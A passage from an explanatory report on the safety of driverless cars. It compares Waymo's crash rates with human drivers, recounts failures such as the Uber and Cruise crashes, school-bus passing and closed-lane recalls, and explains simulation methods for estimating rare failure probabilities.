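More severe crashes are rarer, so estimates of their rate are more uncertain. Three serious crashes could be a lucky result for a fleet that would average six over the same distance, or an unlucky one for a fleet that would average one. The usual 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6, the average at which three or more crashes would have a 2.5% chance, to 8.8, the average at which three or fewer would. Compared with the 58 crashes expected from human drivers, these limits represent a reduction of between 85% and 99%. In June, when the expected number was 50, the lower limit of the reduction was 82%.

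The table shows the same calculation for each level of severity. The calculation treats the human benchmark as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
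| Death | about 6 | 2 | 67% | 96% fewer to 20% more |

The last row needs explaining because Waymo does not report deaths separately, saying that its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Shaban of NBC Bay Area reported on the first fatal crash, in San Francisco in January 2025. A speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. In the second, in September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot and was thrown into the path of another car, according to Understanding AI. The data could include a third fatal crash but probably no more, since Waymo's count of three serious crashes includes fatal ones. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) covers a death in Dallas in August 2026, which was after the data end and outside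 the five areas.

Teoh and colleagues report that human drivers in the areas they studied were in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles away from freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, or about six in 271 million. The rate is twice the national figure of 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, partly because it counts each vehicle in a crash separately.

Two fatal crashes where six were expected is encouraging, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. Six may also be too high for the streets where Waymo drives. Deaths are rarer at low speeds, and nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. If the expected number were four, the interval would run from 94% fewer fatal crashes to 81% more.

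Some would count only the deaths that a car causes. In both fatal crashes, someone else ran into the Waymo or the stopped traffic it was in, so Waymo's cars caused no deaths by this measure. By the rule of three, 271 million miles without such a death support a claim that the rate is at most 1.1 per 100 million miles. If human drivers cause half of the fatal crashes they are in, their rate is also 1.1. On that assumption, Waymo's record is barely enough to support a claim that its cars cause no more fatal crashes per mile than human drivers do.

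A clearer answer may come soon. If the distance doubled and the ratio stayed the same, there would be four fatal crashes against 12 expected. The upper limit for a count of four is 10.2, so Waymo's rate would be significantly below the human rate. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would double its distance in about 16 months. The comparison would hold only if the software and the mix of roads did not change too much in that time.

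Until then, the case that Waymo's cars prevent deaths has to rest on other evidence. The company points out that its cars do not speed, drink or look at phones, which are among the main causes of fatal crashes. It also reconstructed real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These are good reasons to expect fewer deaths of the kinds that people cause, but they are weaker evidence about any new kinds of fatal crash that the software might cause, because a collection of human crashes would not contain them.

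### What the comparison leaves out

The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, so, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge, it reflects how people actually drive rather than how well they could. A careful, sober driver is a harder standard to meet, and some people would think it the right one for a machine. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate on the same streets. The size of the difference is still somewhat reassuring, because careful drivers would need less than a fifth of the average driver's rate of injury crashes to match Waymo's cars. There is no such margin for deaths, in which drink plays a larger part.

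Robotaxis also spend much of their time empty, when a crash can't injure anyone inside. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Of those 31, 19% caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 45% of the crashes with people on board. If every car had carried passengers and the 45% share had applied to all 64 crashes, Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries or unknown outcomes would have been about 66% below the human rate instead of 75%. Empty cars therefore explain some of the reduction in injuries, but not most of it. The airbag figures support this, since an airbag goes off whether or not anyone is in the car.

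The limits of the operating domain are harder to allow for. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo responds that its benchmark covers the same areas and also leaves out freeways, which makes the comparison fair for the streets where the cars drive but does not show that the result holds elsewhere. For example, none of the five areas has much snow, so the data provide practically no evidence about driving in it. The results for city streets also cannot establish how safe the cars are on freeways, where mistakes happen at higher speeds.

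Waymo also pools results from all its software versions. It argues that most of the miles are recent and that splitting them by version would leave too few for each. Both points are true, but today's version could be better or worse than the average. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, said in a comment for Waymo that the consistency of the results across locations strengthens the conclusions. That consistency is some evidence that updates have done little harm so far, at least for common types of crash, but a fault that caused one extra death in 50 million miles would hardly affect the injury figures.

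Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out some dangerous events. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, because police records leave out vehicles that nobody touched. This applies the same rule to robotaxis and human drivers, but a robotaxi that stops in a bad place can cause a crash between two other vehicles. Two of the 78 crashes that Understanding AI reviewed involved no contact with the Waymo. In one of them, a pickup truck swerved off an elevated road after another driver tried to pass the stopped robotaxi. In response to the wider complaint about stopping in traffic, Waymo says its figures include every collision in which someone hits the stopped car. The figures still leave out cases where a robotaxi blocks an ambulance without touching anything. Human drivers do this too, but there is no good count of how often, so nobody can say whether robotaxis are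 better or worse.

### Other operators

No other company publishes enough data for a similar comparison. American operators have to report their crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. In the IIHS study, Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 police-reportable crashes with nobody at the wheel, but without the mileage we can't tell whether its rate was better or worse than Waymo's. The researchers judged the Cruise car to be a likely or possible main contributor in 22% of these crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. Those percentages represent only nine Cruise crashes and ten Waymo crashes, so the difference could easily be chance.

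Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. According to Understanding AI, Tesla reported two injury crashes that July and none from August to mid-March 2026, but it blacks out almost everything important in its reports, including descriptions of what happened. By October 2026, its cars had driven over 3.3 million miles without a supervisor. Human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one serious crash over that distance, so even complete reports could not yet show whether Tesla's cars have serious crashes less often than people do.

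Amazon's Zoox had five injury crashes in the same seven and a half months, and May Mobility, which runs shuttles in several small American cities, had two. Some of these vehicles had a safety driver on board, so their crash records cannot show how they would perform alone. In one of May Mobility's crashes, the driver had fallen asleep with a hand on the steering wheel, which kept the shuttle from turning.

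Baidu's Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, more than any American company except Waymo. But the Chinese government publishes no crash data for robotaxis, and Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove the public's posts about robotaxi crashes and faults. Without a reliable count of these incidents, the mileage is not evidence of safety.

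Outside researchers can check Waymo's record mainly because the company chooses to publish its mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". His researchers had to read hundreds of crash descriptions by hand, which they consider unsustainable as fleets grow. They want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised miles, and to stop them from blacking out whole crash descriptions. Researchers could then calculate a crash rate for every American operator within weeks of a new data release, and notice much sooner if an operator's rate began to get worse.

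## How have driverless cars failed?

Crash rates measure how often driverless cars hurt people, but don't explain much about what went wrong. Investigators and regulators have reconstructed several failures from the cars' data, video and company records. In the two best-known early cases, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian and a Cruise robotaxi dragged another along the road. Most of Waymo's reported failures since 2025 involved no collision. Its cars drove past school buses while children were getting on or off and entered freeway lanes closed for construction.

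### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

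Uber's car was travelling at about 45 miles an hour when its sensors detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact and more than 100 metres away. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it never correctly predicted her path. Uber had not allowed for jaywalkers in the design, according to an NTSB statement quoted by the news site Rappler.

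With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. It was too late to avoid one, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking would only make a crash less severe, leaving that to the safety driver. Hard braking slows a car by roughly 16 miles an hour every second, so it could still have cut the impact speed from 39 miles an hour to around 25.

Uber had weakened the other safeguards too. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled both whenever its software was driving. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one (Fortune, 2019). The remaining driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time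 to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. A camera inside the car recorded drivers, but Uber rarely used the recordings to check on them.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired.

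Crash records for that stretch of road listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries in ten years, but people did walk there. A one-day count after the crash found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists, though a nearby event probably raised the numbers. Brick paving on the median also looked like a footpath. A pedestrian in the road was therefore foreseeable, even with signs telling people to use the crosswalk.

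Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. That is good evidence that the software would have responded earlier in this crash, but weak evidence of how it would respond to other pedestrians, because the engineers already knew what it had to detect. Uber also restored the second crew member, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking available. Those changes would help with mistakes that nobody had yet discovered.

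### The Cruise crash and what regulators heard

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and started to pull over while she was pinned underneath, according to Fortune (2024). The car dragged her 20 feet and injured her severely.

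Pulling over after a side impact is often sensible, since a car that stays in its lane may cause another crash. The Cruise car pulled over because it had misclassified the crash, and this added to the injuries. There was no driver to get out and look under the car before it moved again. The Uber car, by contrast, had done too little about a person it failed to identify.

The next day, Cruise staff briefed regulators and city officials and played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging. According to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, transmission problems kept some viewers from seeing that part, and the staff did not mention it aloud. In early messages to some regulators, Cruise had said only that the car stopped after hitting her.

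Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. According to Cruise, the firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. It found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. The legal scholar Smith (2024) points out that both Cruise and its parent company, General Motors, were the firm's clients, and that the firm's report leaves out General Motors' internal discussions. He also notes that Cruise did mention the dragging in a later report to NHTSA.

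California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. InsideEVs reported that in December the state's utilities commission, which also authorises robotaxi services, ordered Cruise to explain why it had left the dragging out of its original account. By then Cruise's chief executive had resigned, and the company cut 900 jobs, about a quarter of its staff (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Cruise might have kept its permits if it had described the whole crash at once. Regulators often depend on the company for the first account of a failure, so an incomplete account can hide the problem that most needs fixing.

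### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be about to cross. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped at a side street beside such a bus, then drove around its front and along its other side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), and judged that similar earlier incidents were likely, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

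Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In mid-September, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. The software then sometimes judged that a car waiting correctly behind or beside a school bus was obstructing the bus, and the car drove on. The feature had not caused this problem before the update, so testing either one alone might have missed it.

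The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions. It installed a repair between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It said the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 illegal passes of school buses and wanted Waymo to stop driving while children travelled to and from school, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from an NHTSA official to the company. The district also reported five incidents in November after Waymo had announced the repair, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may not yet have received the update.

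That cannot explain an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car's software sent a query to Waymo's remote assistance staff, who advise its cars, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan, who was meant to provide a safeguard, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

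In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a repair was adequate. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The public filing hides the total number of incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

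The repair could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. The faulty update had been in wide use for about nine weeks, while the following year contained roughly 36 weeks of school. If the fleet averaged two million miles a week before the repair and three million after it, it drove six times as far in the later period. With no improvement, about 86% of the incidents would then fall after the repair. If 60% did, the rate per mile would have dropped by 75%. The repair clearly did not stop the violations, but outsiders cannot tell how much it helped because NHTSA has not published the share of incidents that came after it.

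### Dark signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Some Waymo cars stopped at the dark junctions and stayed there, adding to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

A few days later, Waymo said that its cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and so many asked at once that the answers came late. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

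Queues of this kind grow quickly. Suppose 20 people can each answer two questions a minute. They can keep up with 30 questions a minute, but if a power cut raises the number to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new question takes 15 minutes to reach the front. A safeguard that works for one car can therefore fail for a whole fleet because the cars share its capacity. Stopping was also a safe response for each car on its own, but a city full of stopped cars can delay fire engines and ambulances.

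### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries, according to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA's summary when it opened an investigation. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

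Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact, and used a model to estimate that an attentive human driver in the same position would have hit the child at about 14. If that is right, the car reacted better than a person would have. But the estimate assumes that the person would have been driving as fast as the car when the child appeared, and NHTSA is also asking whether that speed was right for the surroundings. A careful driver who saw the children and double-parked cars might already have been going 10 miles an hour. The investigation has not established a defect, so this case is the weakest evidence of a software fault among these cases.

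### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking freeway ramps as closed and entered planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received and responded to information about closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In some cases the software may not have recognised the construction zone, and in others it prioritised avoiding a different hazard.

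Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to issue a recall. The original version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dated 17 June, covers 3,871 vehicles and only outlines the remedy. In an amended version, Waymo told NHTSA that the new software recognised construction zones better, ranked them higher among freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help. Cars began to return to freeways on 25 June.

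Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo vehicles were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents. Waymo finished a further update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three cars entered a coned-off construction area on 9 November, according to a filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Around the same time, another Waymo tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly onto the shoulder.

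The DMV told the press that three cars entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), but Waymo's filing gives a different date. The two dates may refer to separate events. If they refer to the same event, the date matters, because cars that entered the closure on the 5th would not show that the update of the 6th had failed. Waymo's filing is probably more accurate, since the company has the cars' logs.

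On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to both Waymo's commercial and driverless-testing permits. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. On 19 November it filed a new recall for all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). At the end of the month there was still no software remedy, and the cars remained off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 incidents.

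### Recalls as normal practice

A Waymo spokesperson called the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". The company's earlier filings give this some support. In American law, a recall is also a way of reporting a safety defect, and Waymo can repair its cars by software update without calling them in. In May 2025, after its cars had hit gates and chains across the road, Waymo recalled software that it had finished replacing more than four months earlier. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) records that Waymo's safety board ordered that recall to meet the company's reporting obligations.

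| Recall filed | Fault | Vehicles | Remedy at the time of filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Collisions with gates and chains | 1,212 | Finished in December 2024 |
| December 2025 | Driving on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Finished in November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | New software on its way |
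| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving |
| November 2026 | Not responding properly to manual traffic control | 4,488 | Finished in November 2026 |

The number of recalls is a poor measure of danger, because a company that looks for faults and reports them will have more recalls than one that does neither. Waymo also acted fast in some cases. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit and slowed down, but still drove into it. That same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

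But three of the six recalls came before a permanent repair was ready, and the closed-lane recall in November addressed much the same danger as the one in June. A company can find, report and repair faults in the normal way and still put cars back on a type of road before it understands why they fail there.

### Testing four explanations

Four explanations could account for these failures: the situations were unusual, every car had the same fault, repairs missed some variants of a problem, or dangerous driving went unnoticed because it caused no crash. The cases can help to test these explanations, but they cannot give a failure rate, because they include only the times when something went wrong. Nobody outside Waymo knows how many closed freeway lanes its cars encountered that autumn. The 11 failures would be about one in 90 if the cars encountered 1,000, but about one in 9,000 if they encountered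 100,000.

**Unusual situations.** The rarity of the situation best explains the Cruise crash, since few drivers ever have another vehicle throw a person under their car. It also explains the power cut failures fairly well. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the closed-lane failures also arose in unusual circumstances. But roadworks are routine, some of these closures were planned, and school buses stop every school day. The combination of cones, signs and traffic may have been rare, but a large fleet meets rare combinations often. Waymo's cars drive 4 million miles a week, about as far as 300 people drive in a year at 13,000 miles each. A situation that one of those drivers would meet once in 50 years would therefore come up about six times a week across the fleet.

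A software fault can affect every car in a fleet, and the school-bus fault is the clearest example. It reached the fleet through one update, and cars were passing school buses within days of the update's wide release. Waymo stated in the recall that all 3,067 vehicles had the defect. A human driver who misunderstands the rule about school buses endangers people on one route, whereas a software fault can endanger people in every city where the fleet operates. Software updates also let a company repair thousands of cars in less than two weeks, faster than anyone could retrain thousands of drivers.

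Shared faults also make failures cluster. The recall filings list at least 24 closed-lane incidents from April to November 2026, and 15 of them happened on three days. If incidents were independent, a rate of 24 in about 170 days of freeway service would produce a day with three or more about once every six or seven years. The clusters were probably common-cause failures, in which several cars with the same software met the same closure.

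The explanation is incomplete. The remote agent who answered "No" made an individual mistake, although the whole fleet used the procedure that let one answer override the car's cautious behavior. An attentive driver would probably have prevented the Uber crash despite the software fault.

**Repairs that miss variants.** Waymo's cars passed ramp closure signs, then drove between cones, and entered closed lanes again in the autumn, after the company had repaired the software. The November filing lists no incidents between the return to freeways in late June and 1 October. If there were none, the repair may have worked for a while before conditions or the software changed. The November recall also includes Waymo's sixth-generation system, which the June recall did not. The original school-bus repair did not address at least one cause of the violations after November 2025, a wrong answer from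 a person.

Checking a repair on the road takes time. Eight closed-lane incidents occurred in the 37 days up to 6 November. If incidents were independent, it would take 14 days without one to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all, and about 140 days to show that it had fallen by 90%. Clustering makes both periods longer. Waymo learned after only three days that its November update was not enough, but a partial repair that left one incident every few months would have looked like a complete success for much longer.

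**Danger without a crash.** According to Waymo, neither the school-bus fault that led to its 2025 recall nor the closed-lane incidents that led to its November 2026 recall caused a collision, so they did not raise its crash rate. Its fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the California DMV still withdrew its permission to use the state's freeways because its cars had repeatedly driven near construction workers, not because of injuries. The Uber and Cruise cars, by contrast, did hit people.

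To judge these acts fairly, we would still need to compare them with those of human drivers, many of whom also pass stopped school buses. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people do this before it decided on the 2025 recall. Cameras on Austin's school buses record both human-driven and driverless vehicles that pass the stop arms, so the city could compare the two groups if it also knew how many stopped buses each encountered. Neither Waymo nor the DMV has published a comparable count for closed freeway lanes.

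## Can simulation find and measure rare failures?

In a simulator, engineers can test a car on thousands of encounters with stopped school buses or closed freeway lanes in an afternoon without endangering anyone, which makes simulation a good way to find failures. They can also use it to measure failure probabilities far too small to measure on the road, but the results apply to the real world only to the extent that the simulation resembles it.

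### Finding a failure and measuring its frequency

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often the system fails. Engineers need an example of a failure to repair a system, and regulators need to know how often it fails to decide whether to allow it. The surveyed methods treat the system as a black box, so engineers can test it without understanding how it works inside, which suits large neural networks.

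One simulated crash is weak evidence that a car is dangerous, because any car will crash if an oncoming driver swerves into it at the last moment. A search that finds no crash gives some confidence in the car, but a longer search might still find one.

Engineers also have to decide what counts as a failure. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car running a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Whether that is correct depends on how much it endangers other people. The paper therefore uses a continuous measure of safety, such as the shortest time to collision during a run, and estimates how often that measure falls below a threshold in normal traffic.

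### What plain simulation costs

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability *P* is to sample scenarios at their real-world frequencies and count the failures. After *N* runs, the relative error is about 1/√(NP). If *P* is one in a million, getting the error down to 10% takes 100 million runs, which produce about 100 failures. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013) point out in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* that an error of 1% takes 10 billion runs.

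If each run takes a second, 1,000 processors can finish 100 million runs in 28 hours, which a large company can afford. To measure a failure probability of one in a billion, however, the same processors would need more than three years, and the company would have to start again after every software update.

### Importance sampling

Engineers can save most of these runs by making dangerous scenarios more common in the simulator than in reality and then correcting for it. This is *importance sampling*. If *p* is the real distribution of scenarios and *q* the more dangerous one, the estimate is

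P(failure) ≈ (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here I(xᵢ) is 1 if run *i* ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. The weight p/q corrects for the exaggeration, so a failure in a scenario that is a thousand times as common in the simulator as on the road counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose a car crashes only when a child runs onto an icy road from behind a parked van. The engineers make the ice, the parked van and the running child each occur in half of the simulated trips.

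| Condition | Real frequency | Simulated frequency | p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child runs into the road | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.002 |
| The road is icy | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 0.02 |
| A parked van hides the child | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 0.2 |

If the conditions are independent, they coincide on one real trip in a million but on one simulated trip in eight. Each crash has a weight of 0.002 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.000008. About 125 of 1,000 runs will end in a crash, so the estimate is 125 × 0.000008 / 1,000, or one in a million, with an error of about 8%. Estimating the rate with an error of 10% takes 700 runs instead of 100 million.

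Suppose the car also crashes whenever a cyclist approaches out of a low sun, which happens on four trips in a million, and the engineers did not know to make these encounters more common in the test. The true crash probability is then five in a million. But 249 out of 250 such tests would include no such encounter, and would still give an estimate of one in a million, a fifth of the true figure, with an apparent error of 8%. In the remaining test, a single crash with a weight of up to 7 could make the estimate more than a thousand times too high. The estimates would be correct on average over many tests, but the engineers run only one.

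Kroese and colleagues report a milder case from an actual calculation. They estimated the probability that at least 48 of 80 independent parts fail when each fails 10% of the time. With a poorly fitted *q*, a typical estimate was 3 × 10⁻²⁸, with an estimated error of 30%. The true value is 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸, nearly three times that estimate.

Engineers can reduce this danger by searching for failures before they choose *q*. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, recommends in its article *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* finding the likely failure region, aiming tests at it and only then certifying a probability. Corso and colleagues describe another way to find the region: studying earlier, weaker versions of a learned system, which fail more often but in related ways. Both approaches help with failures that the search can reach, but they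 could still miss the low-sun cyclist.

Long scenarios are harder because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for every choice other road users make. A drive involves thousands of these small choices, so a few runs can dominate the result. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) addresses this with a *q* that depends on the current state of the simulation. Such a *q* could make sudden braking by another car more common only when that car is close.

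### Moving towards the failure in stages

If failures are so rare that a first batch of runs contains none, engineers can use the *cross-entropy method* to find a better *q* from the runs that came closest to failing. They simulate a batch of realistic scenarios, keep the most dangerous (for example, the top tenth), and adjust *q* so that scenarios like these become typical. They then simulate scenarios drawn from the new *q* and repeat the process until many runs end in failure. They use the final *q* for importance sampling. The method is named after the measure of distance between distributions that they minimise when they adjust *q*.

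Kroese and colleagues demonstrate the method on a project of ten tasks, some of which must wait for others. Each task takes one unit of time on average, and the project counts as a failure if it takes 20 units or more. In the first batch of 100,000 simulated projects, the slowest tenth took at least 7.05 units. That threshold rose to 11.09, 14.69 and 17.87 in the next three batches and reached 20 in the fifth. A final million runs gave a failure probability of 1.72 in a million, with an estimated error of 2%. A million runs of plain simulation gave three in a million, with an error of 60%. Plain simulation would need around 1.5 billion runs to reduce its error to 2%.

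*Subset simulation* also works in stages but does not require engineers to describe the dangerous scenarios with a formula for *q*. *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001) introduced it as a way to write a small probability as a product of larger ones. Suppose engineers score each run by how close the car came to hitting someone:

1. They simulate 1,000 realistic scenarios and keep the closest 100, in which the car came within 5 metres, say.
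2. They make small random changes to these 100 to produce 1,000 new scenarios that also come within 5 metres, in realistic proportions.
3. They keep the closest 100 of the new ones, perhaps within 3 metres, and continue until the distance is zero.

If each stage keeps a tenth of its runs and those kept at the sixth stage end in a crash, the crash probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If the runs were independent, 1,000 at each stage would give an error of about 23%, and about 32,000 in total would reduce it to 10%. In practice more runs are needed, because the altered scenarios resemble the ones they came from and so are not independent.

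Both methods need a score that worsens gradually as a failure approaches. Braking slightly too late produces such a score, but a network that suddenly stops recognising a pedestrian may not, because a nearly identical scene can look safe. The early stages may then discard the scenarios that would have led to the crash.

### Searching for the most likely way to fail

In *adaptive stress testing*, researchers use reinforcement learning, the technique behind the traffic-signal controllers described earlier, to make a system fail. The learner controls the system's surroundings, such as the turns and climbs of nearby aircraft, and receives a reward when a failure occurs. If the aircraft miss each other, it loses points in proportion to the distance between them. It also loses points for every improbable disturbance, so the most likely path to a failure scores highest. The method explores a tree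 of possible futures and spends more time on the branches that have scored well.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Plain simulation of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time.

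Several of the failures depended on timing. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond to an instruction to climb. The instruction was sensible when ACAS X gave it, but by the time the pilot obeyed, the pilot's aircraft was below the other one and climbed towards it. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received the same instruction and flew towards each other without gaining vertical separation, because ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs and each had received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew of this problem, so finding it again is good evidence that the search can detect real design flaws without guidance on where to look.

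The 18% comes from the adversarial search and is not an accident rate. In nearly 6 million simulated encounters without that search, a later prototype had a near mid-air collision in 0.017%, compared with 0.022% for TCAS, the system it was to replace. Unlike real flight, the simulation had sensors with no noise and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, and it left out the early warnings that alert pilots to nearby traffic. Lee and colleagues think some of the sudden manoeuvres the search found are even rarer in reality than in their model.

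They also ran two simulators side by side to find encounters in which only one system failed. In each direction they searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each. They found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. A car company could compare a software update with the previous version in the same way. Such a comparison might catch a change like Waymo's 2025 update, after which its cars began to drive past stopped school buses, provided that the simulator contains school buses and models the traffic around them well.

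### Training the traffic to be dangerous

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) combined a learned adversary with importance sampling to measure a crash rate as well as find crashes. Most vehicles in the simulator behave like recorded human drivers. At selected moments, a neural network raises the probability that one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in front of the test car. The weights p/q then correct the crash rate for the extra danger.

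Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at the related task of finding crashes because almost none of the training data involved danger. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the moments when no crash could happen soon and joined the rest together, which is why the method is called "dense". In the basic highway test, this removed 99.8% of the time steps.

The table compares the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

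| Setting | Tests in normal traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
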